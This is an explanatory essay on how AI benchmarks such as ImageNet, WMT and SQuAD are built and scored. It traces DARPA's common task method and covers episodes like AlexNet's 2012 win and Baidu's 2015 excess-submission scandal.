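# How AI Benchmarks Gain Authority, and What Gains on Them Show

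## What a benchmark is and what its scores are taken to show

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule that a research community shares in order to compare models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples, so nobody can tell how good it is by reading its code. A benchmark lets everyone test their models on the same thing. For a few benchmarks, such as ImageNet for recognising objects in photographs, WMT for translation and SQuAD for reading comprehension, researchers in the field came to expect a score from any serious new model. People well outside those fields came to treat rising scores as progress in AI itself.

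### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem for the model to learn, a dataset in two portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. One of its examples is MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits. The model gets a small greyscale picture of one digit and must return a number from 0 to 9. The usual version has 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, and the metric is accuracy, the share of test pictures the model gets right. Yann LeCun, one of the creators, kept the leaderboard on his personal website. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reprints it as it stood in February 1999, when error rates ran from 12 percent for a simple linear method down to 0.7 percent for the best neural network, which was then the state of the art (SOTA), or best score so far. Current methods reach about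 99.87 percent accuracy, so MNIST is now saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to separate them.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) uses "task" to mean a particular specification of a problem, as the dataset represents it. For example, the ImageNet task consists of a fixed set of photographs and a fixed list of labels, whereas "image classification" covers any picture and any set of labels.

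Researchers fit a model to the training set and keep the test set apart, because a model can do well on examples it was trained on just by memorising them. Many benchmarks add a third set, called the validation or development set, for checking a model during development. In the strictest arrangement, which the US defence research agency DARPA made standard in the late 1980s, a neutral referee keeps the test answers hidden from competitors. Practice is often looser. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, the 2014 paper on one of the best-known ImageNet entries, used the public validation images as its test set for most experiments. Its team sent only some of the models to the official server.

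### ImageNet, WMT and SQuAD

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs. The benchmark is an annual competition that grew out of it and ran from 2010 to 2017, but most people who say "ImageNet" mean the classification data from the 2012 round. The model receives a photograph and returns up to five labels from a list of 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are breeds of dog. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Each image has one correct label, and the score is the share of images for which the model's labels don't include it.

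WMT began in 2006 as a workshop on machine translation and is now a yearly conference. Its organisers release new source texts each year for teams to translate, so there is no single WMT test set, and a result means little without its year and language pair. The official ranking is based on human judgments. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Professional annotators checked the systems' output for errors in about half of the 30 language pairs. Researchers who reuse old WMT texts between rounds can seldom afford human evaluation, and for many years they mostly reported an automatic score called BLEU.

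The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading comprehension. The model receives a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question about it, and must answer with a stretch of text from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity. If asked what causes precipitation to fall, the model should return "gravity". To build the dataset, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. They divided the data by article, so the test paragraphs come from articles absent from the training set. Two metrics, exact match and F1, compare the model's answers with those people gave.

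### How the scoring works

Suppose a photograph shows a strawberry and an apple, and its one official label is "strawberry". A model that lists "apple" first and "strawberry" second is wrong under the top-1 rule, which counts only the first label, but right under the top-5 rule, which accepts the official label anywhere in the first five. The ImageNet organisers adopted top-5 for such cases because they had more than a million images and could not feasibly label everything in each one.

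The rule gives odd results in some cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a picture of a miniature schnauzer. A model that answers "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full credit, while one that answers with two other kinds of schnauzer and an Irish terrier gets none.

SQuAD's exact match is the strictest of these rules. The answer earns a point only if it is identical to one of the answers on file, leaving aside punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives part marks. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that occur in the key, recall (R) is the share of the key's words that the model returned, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

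$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model returns "Broncos". Exact match is 0. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If a question has several accepted answers, the highest score among them is used, and the final score is the average over all questions.

People lose marks the same way. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the others' and got 77.0 percent exact match and 86.8 percent F1. In most of the mismatches, the two people agreed on the answer but highlighted different amounts of text, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

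Translation is harder to score, because a sentence has many good translations. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed counting how many word sequences a machine's output shares with one or more human reference translations. Take this reference and two candidate translations, made up for illustration:

- Reference: the committee approved the new budget on Friday morning
- Candidate A: the committee approved the new budget on Monday
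- Candidate B: on Friday morning the committee passed the new budget

Candidate A has eight words, of which seven occur in the reference. Of its seven two-word sequences six match, of its six three-word sequences five, and of its five four-word sequences four. These shares are the precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a reference, which stops a program from scoring well by repeating "the". BLEU is the geometric mean of the four, times a brevity penalty (BP) for output that is shorter than the reference:

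$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference. Candidate A, which gets the day wrong, has a mean of 0.84 and a penalty of 0.88 for having eight words to the reference's nine, so its score is 0.74. Candidate B is correct but scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

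Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU was unreliable on single sentences and meant it only for averages over a whole test set. They tested it on translations of about 500 Chinese sentences by three commercial systems and two people, and it ranked the five in the same order as human judges did. The scores are harder to interpret than the ranking because they depend on the number of reference translations. The same human translation scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

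### High status, and three kinds of progress

Most datasets never acquire much authority. A high-status benchmark is one that authors are expected to report results on, that brings prestige to whoever has the top score, and that outsiders cite as a sign of progress. ImageNet meets the last criterion as clearly as any benchmark does. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls the winning error rate "a fair proxy for the field's progress" over the decade. Raji and colleagues note that people have also cited ImageNet gains as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI, a much broader claim than its 1,000 categories were designed to support.

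*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), part of a yearly survey of the field, also tracks progress on SQuAD. It charts the best F1 score from 67.75 in August 2016 to September 2018, when it passed a human level that the report gives as 91.22 (the original paper's figure was 86.8). The same passage wrongly describes the questions as multiple-choice. A score can evidently become a reference point for readers who have only a rough idea of the test behind it.

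"Progress" in such passages can mean at least three things. One is a better method, meaning a technique that beats its rivals given the same data and effort, and would beat them elsewhere too. The Netflix Prize, a film-rating competition that ended in 2009, brought this kind of progress. Researchers had proposed a technique called matrix factorisation for recommending films as early as 1998, but according to *Datasets*, only the competition's leaderboard established that it outperformed the usual alternatives.

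It can also mean that models now recognise objects, translate or read better in general, or that a system is more useful to someone with a task to do. Usefulness also depends on factors other than accuracy, such as running costs and whether users can understand why the system gave its answer.

Often one of the three improves without the others. Machine learning researchers spent years refining classifiers on small datasets of irises and mushrooms, but the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, could see no effect of this work on botany or mycology. A company can also get a much more useful product by training an old method on more data.

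### From a score to a claim about progress

Getting from a test score to any of these claims takes several steps, and each needs its own support. The table lists these steps for a model with a top-5 error of 5 percent on ImageNet. The middle three follow Freiesleben and Zezulka, who call them generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization.

| Level | The claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
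| This test set | The model misses the label on 5 percent of these images | The labels are right and the scoring is correct |
| Fresh data from the same source | It would miss about 5 percent of new images from the same collection process | The test images are a large random sample, and had no influence on the model |
| Other data for the same task | It does about as well on other photograph collections | Performance survives a change of pictures, categories and metric |
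| The ability in the name | It is good at recognising objects in images | The categories, pictures and metric fairly represent that ability |
| Progress in general | Computer vision, or AI, has advanced | The gain reflects a better method, a broader ability or a more useful system |

The step to fresh data is the only one with a standard mathematical treatment. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for a test item, $y_i$ for its correct answer and $\ell$ for the penalty, which is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The benchmark yields the average penalty over $n$ test items, and the quantity of interest is the average over everything the same source could produce:

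$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \qquad \text{as an estimate of} \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

With 100,000 independent test images and an error of 5 percent, chance alone moves the estimate by only about 0.14 percentage points either way (a 95 percent margin). The main worry with ImageNet is therefore independence rather than sample size. The training data may include test questions or answers (contamination), or researchers may have designed each new model in light of earlier results on the same test set (adaptive reuse). Adaptive reuse can fit a whole field's models to one set of images without anyone cheating.

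No formula covers the steps after that. Researchers can check whether performance carries over to other photographs by collecting some. Whether 1,000 categories and a top-5 rule amount to "recognising objects" is partly a conceptual question, which measurement theorists call construct validity. Raji and colleagues direct most of their criticism at this question. They accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing methods on a well-defined problem, but deny that any finite dataset can stand for a general ability such as understanding language. If one step fails, every claim that rests on it loses its support, even if the rest of the argument is sound.

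A benchmark's ranking, the order in which it places models, can hold up even when their scores do not. If two models score 80 and 75 on the original test but 70 and 65 on fresh data, the original scores were misleading but the ranking held. Rankings can also stay the same when the scoring rules change. When Papineni and colleagues cut the number of reference translations from four to one, which changes what a BLEU score means, the systems kept their order. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the ImageNet organisers got the same ordering from top-1 error, top-5 error and a third measure that penalised near misses less. Freiesleben and Zezulka reviewed the research on ImageNet and conclude that its rankings support claims about other image data much better than its scores do.

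Rankings can also be unreliable. In WMT's 2025 round, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic metrics in all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had already warned that automatic scores may favour systems that produce several translations and pick one using a metric similar to those used for scoring. In its plans for the next round, WMT (2026) dropped the preliminary automatic ranking.

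Changing the data can mislead in the same way as changing the metric. In the 1990s, an older technique, the support vector machine, did about as well as neural networks on handwritten digits. According to *Datasets*, this was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled. Neural networks were clearly better on ImageNet.

To support a claim that one method is better than another, a benchmark only has to produce a ranking that also holds outside the benchmark. Claims about ability or usefulness usually also require evidence of how well a system performs in absolute terms, since the best of ten translation systems may still not be good enough for a hospital's patient leaflets.

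## Histories and interviews: how shared tests became the rule

For about three decades after AI became a field in the 1950s, its researchers had no generally accepted test for deciding which of two approaches worked better. The solution came out of speech recognition, where funders had stopped believing researchers' claims. Most of the evidence for this history comes from participants' recollections and archives.

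### Pierce's attack on translation and speech research

John R. Pierce was a research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1966 he chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. Liberman points out in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a pioneer of speech recognition, that the report still recommended basic research in computational linguistics and compared its challenges to those of particle physics.

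Pierce's second attack, a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, was much blunter. He compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". In his view, the typical researcher built an elaborate system on a hunch. The system did very little or failed for obscure reasons, so nobody learned anything: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Pierce thought a general dictation machine would need a native speaker's command of English, which implied that engineers should leave the problem alone until the science was ready.

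According to Liberman, the letter did even more damage than the report. IBM carried on, but most other American companies and universities either left speech recognition or worked on very limited tasks, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary. DARPA (then called ARPA) still funded some work, setting up a speech-understanding project in 1971. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, says that the project lasted six years and was deemed a success because it "met its goals". Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, date it to 1972–1975 and describe it as a last attempt with the older methods.

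Meeting one's own goals is weak evidence when each laboratory picks its own test, because the tests could differ greatly in difficulty. The IBM group, led by Jelinek, measured difficulty by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a program has to choose between at each step. If $H$ is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits, then perplexity is $2^H$. By Jelinek's figures, IBM's first test had a perplexity of about 7 and ARPA's only 2, so the same error rate would have reflected quite different levels of performance on the two tests.

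### How DARPA had judged research until then

The rest of AI had no better way of settling such questions. Koch and Peterson, whose history draws on archives and 45 interviews, describe DARPA as the field's main benefactor, which gave a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions. "Fund people, not projects!" was the motto of J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programs. An official history they quote says the program managers lacked the expertise to assess the work. They went by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grantees gave talks. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum recalled that DARPA staff even wrote the military justifications for his group's proposals, because they found the researchers' attempts ridiculous.

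Researchers also disagreed among themselves about what intelligence was. John McCarthy thought of it as logical reasoning, Marvin Minsky thought it emerged from many limited modules interacting, and Frank Rosenblatt wanted to imitate neurons. Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems such as puzzles and virtual blocks, but success there seldom carried over to larger problems. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, which reason from handwritten if-then rules. These also disappointed, and by the end of the decade the field had lost much of its funding.

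### The contests of 1987 and 1988

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget for speech recognition, wanted a quick way to see what the agency was getting for its money. According to Koch and Peterson, he proposed a competition in which each team would build a program to transcribe speech, and DARPA would test the programs on a recording that was new to them. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant. Every team would also have to share its methods, so that the field would gain the "simple, clear, sure knowledge" that Pierce had found missing.

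Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. It had two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on rules. The firm BBN entered a hidden Markov model (HMM), which treats speech as the audible result of a hidden sequence of states. Its designers estimate from recordings how probable each sound and each change of state is. Jelinek's group at IBM had already put the statistical approach into a formula. If $A$ is the recorded sound and $W$ a possible sequence of words, the program should choose

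$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_{W} \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

Here $P(A \mid W)$ is the probability of that sound if somebody speaks those words, and $P(W)$ is the probability that somebody speaks them. Both are estimated from examples, so more data and faster computers can improve the system without anyone writing new rules.

BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Since that might have been a fluke, DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and this time the HMM beat the rule-based system decisively. Koch and Peterson give no scores for either contest. Because the first contest had only two entrants, BBN might have won it by having better engineers rather than a better method. The second contest is stronger evidence, although Koch and Peterson don't say which methods the additional teams used.

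Those involved acknowledged that the metric was crude. Jelinek quotes a sentence from the ARPA material, "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" If one program returns "chips" for "ships" and another leaves out "in", both get seven of the eight words right, but only the first loses the meaning.

### Three parts and several inventors

This arrangement is now known as the Common Task Framework. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) describes three parts: a defined prediction task built on publicly available data, a held-out test set, and an automatic metric. In DARPA's version, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was the neutral party that created the test data and scored the systems. Since all teams share the same task and training data, none can look good by choosing an easier problem, and scores don't depend on a judge's taste because the metric is automatic and fixed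 beforehand.

Participants and historians disagree about who devised the shared-test method. Liberman's 2010 obituary gives Jelinek the leading role and says Wayne "adopted the idea" for a program starting in 1986. But Liberman's *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016) says DARPA "invented" it. Church's tribute to Wayne, *Emerging trends* (2017), credits Wayne, as does Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024). Koch and Peterson name Sears.

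Much of the disagreement depends on which part of the method is meant. Jelinek's group compared algorithms on fixed data with fixed metrics, but only inside one company. By Liberman's own account, DARPA added competition between research groups. Sears may well have been the first to propose tying grants to the result, with Wayne turning the proposal into a working program. But an obituary and a tribute are likely to be generous to their subjects, and none of these accounts quotes a document from 1985 that would settle the matter.

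The origin of the name is also unclear. Campolo attributes "common task framework" to Liberman, but Liberman's obituary of Jelinek uses "common task method". AAAI, the main professional association for AI, also uses "DARPA's Common Task Method" in its preview of an article by Liberman and Wayne. By 2017, the statistician David Donoho was writing about the "CTF", in a passage Campolo quotes.

Shared test data were much older than any of this. Orr and Kang describe an example from the early 1960s, when two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. One published method had a reported accuracy of 78.4 percent on hand-printed characters, but it got 19.6 percent when Highleyman and Kamentsky tried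 it on their own data. One of that method's inventors later trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which is probably the first documented split into training and test data. Highleyman thought a proper standard should be more complete than his dataset, but laboratories used it because it was available, even though no funder required it and no grant depended on the score.

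### Organic and formal evaluation

Koch and Peterson call the usual way of judging science "organic evaluation". Reviewers decide whether a paper deserves publication, and other researchers then judge its worth by citing it, building on it or ignoring it. They weigh many values, including novelty, robustness, cost and theoretical interest, and a verdict can take years. In formal evaluation, a central body picks one or a few values, standardises the procedure and gets a quick answer, as in a clinical trial. In the program note *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, Wayne (1991) wrote that DARPA's work in this area would "emphasize objective performance evaluation".

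One number settled a dispute that decades of argument had not. This was partly because the teams entered under a known criterion before anyone knew who would win. In an argument about theories, by contrast, the loser can always reply that the other side values the wrong thing. It also helped that rule-based and statistical programs both produce transcripts, which a referee can score without knowing how either program works.

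Koch and Peterson connect the second point to what the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenters' regress. Scientists who dislike a result can say that the experiment was badly done. To show that it was done well, the other side needs to know the right result, which is what is in dispute. In speech recognition, the right result is a transcript that any listener can check. Early AI had no comparable check, because nobody could say what a correct theory of intelligence would look like.

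The contests, however, showed only which system transcribed more words correctly. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's HMMs, remembers theory-minded linguists deriding such models as "dumb engineering". Those linguists had no reason to conclude from a count of correct words that the models explained anything about language. Campolo argues that benchmarks pacify conflicts by setting theoretical questions aside, which fits this case better than the idea that the contests refuted the linguists.

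For a long time, researchers also valued qualities other than accuracy. Pat Langley, the first editor of the first machine learning journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as empirical results. Many papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that learned from little data could therefore look good even if its final score was lower. Koch and Peterson say that tables of accuracy have since largely replaced these curves.

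By 2017, researchers who held the older values were having to defend them. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, compared deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) to alchemy because nobody understood why the methods worked. Yann LeCun answered that ignoring methods that work better because they lack a theory is like looking for lost keys under the street light instead of where you lost them.

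### Did the contests cause the change?

Interviews are good evidence about how the contests worked and why DARPA wanted them. The accounts agree that distrust was the main motive. An abstract for a conference talk, published by the US scientific society AAAS (2011), traces the common tasks to "an attempt to ensure against fraud". Liberman says, more mildly, that DARPA had to persuade sceptics that the new program would avoid glamour and deceit. The accounts also agree that researchers at first complained of being back in first grade or kindergarten, but that soon some were testing their systems every hour, and laboratories without DARPA funding joined in.

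It is much harder to establish from recollections that the contests made statistical methods win. Church says that no other sort of program could have been funded at the time. Wayne's colleagues are well placed to say what DARPA would have refused to fund, but they can only guess what would have happened to speech recognition without DARPA. Koch and Peterson interviewed the officials who had introduced formal evaluation, along with Makhoul, whose side won. Many leaders of the older school had died, so former students had to speak for them. Official archives have a similar bias, since they mostly preserve what the agency intended and paid for. Koch and Peterson also analysed 90,000 papers, but these start in 1993, too late to compare what researchers worked on before and after the contests.

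Faster computers and more digital data are a rival explanation. HMMs had existed since the 1960s, but Makhoul told Koch and Peterson that computers had been too weak and digital data too scarce to train them properly. Both constraints were easing in the 1980s anyway. IBM researchers had promised management a statistical system that could take dictation from a 5,000-word vocabulary in close to real time by 1984, and Jelinek says his group delivered it, three years before the first DARPA contest. He also thinks the best system in ARPA's 1970s project was clearly Dragon, an HMM system that Jim and Janet Baker built as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon.

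Jelinek was not neutral about HMMs. But if he is right about Dragon, the better method had already won once without the field adopting it. This suggests that the shared test and the money behind it mattered in 1987. The contests probably sped up a change that hardware and data had made possible.

Donoho makes the broader causal claim that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the Common Task Framework systematically. The pattern may hold even if the framework didn't cause the success. Transcription, for instance, has clear right answers and plenty of examples, so it is easy both to benchmark and to learn from data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts that benchmarks have driven progress but calls the scientific case for them "far less clear".

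In their 2024 paper, Koch and Peterson argued that benchmarks came first and provided "the perfect soil" for deep learning. The later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, argues that each influenced the other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large neural networks excel. Because these networks are opaque, they are harder to judge in other ways, so researchers come to depend more on benchmarks. The later version also describes early AI as a field with "weak organic evaluation". If so, the failures of early AI are weak evidence of how well peer review and open argument would have served the field had they been working properly.

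### From DARPA's referee to public leaderboards

DARPA extended its method to information extraction, summarisation, machine translation and other language problems. In 1992 it and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly workshop where teams test search methods on common data. The idea also spread outside these programs in looser forms. The UCI repository, which David Aha and fellow graduate students started at the University of California, Irvine, in 1987, collected small datasets, including the iris and mushroom ones that Wagstaff complained about. Bell Labs researchers built MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from NIST data (Koch and Peterson date this to 1993, five years before the usual date). In both cases anyone could download the answers along with the data, so researchers scored their own models and readers had to trust the scores they reported.

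Conferences began to run competitions, such as the KDD Cup in data mining, without DARPA or NIST, and companies took over much of the sponsorship. Koch and Peterson say that a state-of-the-art result eventually became necessary, but not sufficient, for publication at the major machine learning conferences.

Orr and Kang describe how a dataset can become a benchmark almost by accident, without any authority having to impose it. A team tests a new model on whatever data are convenient, and the paper does well. Later teams that want to claim an improvement have to use the same data, and each of their papers makes the dataset harder to avoid. Building a better dataset takes a lot of money and time, and its makers usually still have to report results on the old one.

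Orr and Kang see the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, as completing machine learning's transformation into a kind of sport. Netflix released 100 million film ratings by 480,189 customers and offered $1 million for predictions 10 percent more accurate than its own. About 40,000 teams formed. Netflix kept a private test set to judge entries, in addition to the one entrants could use. A public leaderboard ranked the teams, and in the final hours competitors kept refreshing the page to see where they stood.

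The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never put it into use because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Netflix had also started streaming in 2007, and by 2009 it could see what people watched, which made predicting their star ratings much less important. Orr and Kang object that the leaderboard did not account for the cost of running the winning system or whether anyone still needed the prediction.

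### How a run of records creates the expectation of more

Once a benchmark has been used for a few years, its results form a series. Koch and Peterson say that researchers learned to read small gains as steady progress and large jumps as major innovations, the best-known jump being a neural network's win in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Small gains are also attractive in themselves. In a 2015 talk that Campolo quotes, Liberman compared repeated training and testing to a gambling game and called it "addictive".

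Campolo examines how such a series shapes expectations. The idea of a state of the art includes no end point by which to judge how far the field has come. People who have watched one record follow another expect the next improvement to resemble the last. When a benchmark nears saturation, researchers build a harder one with more room for improvement, as when SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests. The old series flattens out, but a new one begins, so the expectation survives. Campolo sees something conservative in expecting the future to bring more of the same.

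He offers this as a hypothesis in a short commentary, without measuring anyone's expectations. One arithmetical point in its favour is that a chart of record scores never shows a decline, however many new models fall short of the record, because a lower score does not replace the old best.

Companies can now also choose which results the public sees. When Google launched its Gemini models in 2023, it tested them on more than 50 benchmarks and announced state-of-the-art results on 30. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that AI developers highlight and concludes that they work less as standardised measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". DARPA chose the task in its contests, so a developer who scored poorly could not substitute a different test.

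## Case histories: ImageNet, WMT and SQuAD

DARPA could impose a test on researchers because it was paying them. Nobody had that power over the people who adopted ImageNet, the 2014 WMT test sets, SQuAD or MMLU (a later exam for language models), but each became nearly compulsory in a different way.

### Building ImageNet

When Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet as a junior professor at Princeton, the most popular dataset for object recognition covered 20 kinds of object. Most computer vision researchers were working on algorithms, and *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) describes the decision to concentrate on data as "fairly contrarian". *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) reports that senior colleagues told Li the project was too ambitious and that funding agencies turned it down.

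The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges these sets in a hierarchy. "Greyhound" comes under "dog", and "dog" under "mammal". Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on WordNet, told Li about an abandoned side project to find one picture for every concept in the database. Li wanted hundreds for each. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the paper that launched the dataset, describes a plan to fill most of WordNet's 80,000 synonym sets with 500 to 1,000 images each.

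Finding pictures was easy, because search engines would return thousands for any noun. But only about one result in ten showed what it was supposed to, so somebody had to check them. Li first tried Princeton undergraduates. In the slides of a 2017 talk, Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, reproduce the calculation that ended this plan. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images in each, three checks per image and a speed of two images per second, the work would take

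$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2} = 600{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

of one person's time, without sleep. Letting an algorithm do most of the sorting would have been faster, but then the labels could only have been as good as the best algorithms of the time. That would have defeated the purpose of a test meant to improve on them.

Amazon had just opened Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small paid tasks. Through it, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries looked at candidate pictures for ImageNet and said whether each one showed a given concept. A picture went into the dataset if enough workers agreed that it did. Denton and colleagues point out that ImageNet's creators did not disclose what they paid the workers.

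ImageNet launched with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, which its creators considered about a tenth of the finished dataset. According to Luccioni and Crawford's *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024), the 2011 release had 14 million images in 21,841 categories, and ImageNet never reached the 50 million images its creators had promised in the launch paper.

### The contest before and after AlexNet

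To turn the large ImageNet dataset into a benchmark, the organisers copied PASCAL VOC, a European contest that had run since 2005 with public training images and hidden test answers. The ImageNet challenge of 2010 had the same design with 50 times as many categories. The organisers picked the first 1,000 categories at random from those available and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 of them with breeds of dog, to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. The list that computer vision researchers used to measure progress for a decade therefore depended a good deal on chance and on one year's research interests.

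Few teams entered the challenge in its first years. Russakovsky and colleagues list 11 in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. The winning top-5 error was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. Those early systems extracted hand-designed features, such as the directions of edges in small patches of the picture, and passed them to a fairly simple classifier.

Only one of the six entries in 2012 used a convolutional neural network, which slides many small pattern detectors across a picture and learns from examples what they should detect. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the network, later known as AlexNet, at the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), their paper, gives its size as 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The method was decades old, but fitting so many parameters took over a million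 labelled images, which ImageNet now supplied, and the processing power of graphics chips.

AlexNet won easily, with 16.4 percent error against 26.2 percent for the runner-up when trained on the same data as everyone else. The 15.3 percent usually quoted comes from a version that had also trained on extra ImageNet pictures from outside the contest data. Li and Krishna overstate the gap when they write that AlexNet's accuracy was 41 percent higher than the runner-up's. Using the 15.3 figure, its error was about 41 percent lower and its accuracy about 15 percent higher (84.7 percent against 73.8).

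Even the smaller gap was very large by the contest's standards. The best system without a neural network did slightly worse in 2012 than the winner had in 2011, though the new dog breeds may have made the test harder. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. Thirty-six teams entered in 2014. The winning error rate fell to 11.7 percent in 2013, 6.7 percent in 2014 and 3.57 percent in 2015.

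Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, the best-known champions of neural networks, later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" the method until this contest (quoted in Dotan and Milli (2019), *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*). This is the winners' account, but the entry lists support it. Neural networks had already produced large gains in speech recognition and on other vision problems, but those results had not had the same effect. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers who answer questions in Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023), *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, says that the method carried a stigma and that overcoming it took "striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood". Without such benchmarks, he says, the change might have come many years later, if at all.

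Wilson's explanation is plausible, but ImageNet's credibility can't have come from popularity, because very few people were competing on it in 2012. More likely, vision researchers trusted it because they already trusted this kind of contest from PASCAL VOC and could see that the organisers had no stake in neural networks. Li and Deng's slides list the comeback of neural networks under "unexpected outcomes".

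### Thirty accounts

By 2015 the ImageNet challenge mattered enough for a large company to get into serious trouble over it. The test server stayed open between yearly rounds so researchers could score new models for their papers. The organisers limited submissions to two a week to keep anyone from tuning a model to the hidden answers.

In May 2015, the Chinese internet company Baidu announced a record low error rate of 4.58 percent on ImageNet. The Register (2015) reported rates of 4.8 percent for Google and 4.94 percent for Microsoft. Baidu's lead over Google was roughly 200 photographs out of 100,000. In June, the ImageNet organisers (2015) said that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November and mid-May, including more than 40 in five days in March. The submission limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

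According to the organisers, repeated submissions let a team test many slightly different versions of one model and report whichever did best, partly by luck. The team could also use test results to decide what to work on next, a form of adaptive reuse. The organisers declared Baidu's results not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to submit again for 12 months.

The team leader, Ren Wu, signed an apology for what it called a mistake. Baidu then dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless". Companies were now competing over a fifth of a percentage point on a test of recognising objects and dog breeds, and a gain that small was worth announcing to the press. The organisers, as hosts, could count submissions because every one had to pass through their server.

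### ImageNet as everyday equipment

Meanwhile ImageNet had gained a second use, which outlasted the contest. A network that has learned to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart has also learned to pick out edges, textures and shapes, which is useful for other tasks. Researchers therefore began to train networks on ImageNet first, a step called pretraining, and then adjust them with much less data to detect pedestrians or write captions. In 2022, Li and Krishna wrote that "for better or for worse" almost every method in computer vision used models pretrained on ImageNet. One exception they named was medical imaging, since everyday photos don't show tumours and crowdworkers can't label scans.

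The contest ended in 2017, with a winning error of 2.25 percent. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes ImageNet as essentially finished as a benchmark by then. The data stayed in use because so much software and so many published results depended on it. In 2021, ImageNet's creators released a revised version from which they had removed thousands of categories of people, many of which were offensive. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 pretrained models in timm, a popular library of vision software. Twenty of the models were newer than the revision, but only one of the 65 used it. Another 24 used the 2011 release, which the official website no longer offered.

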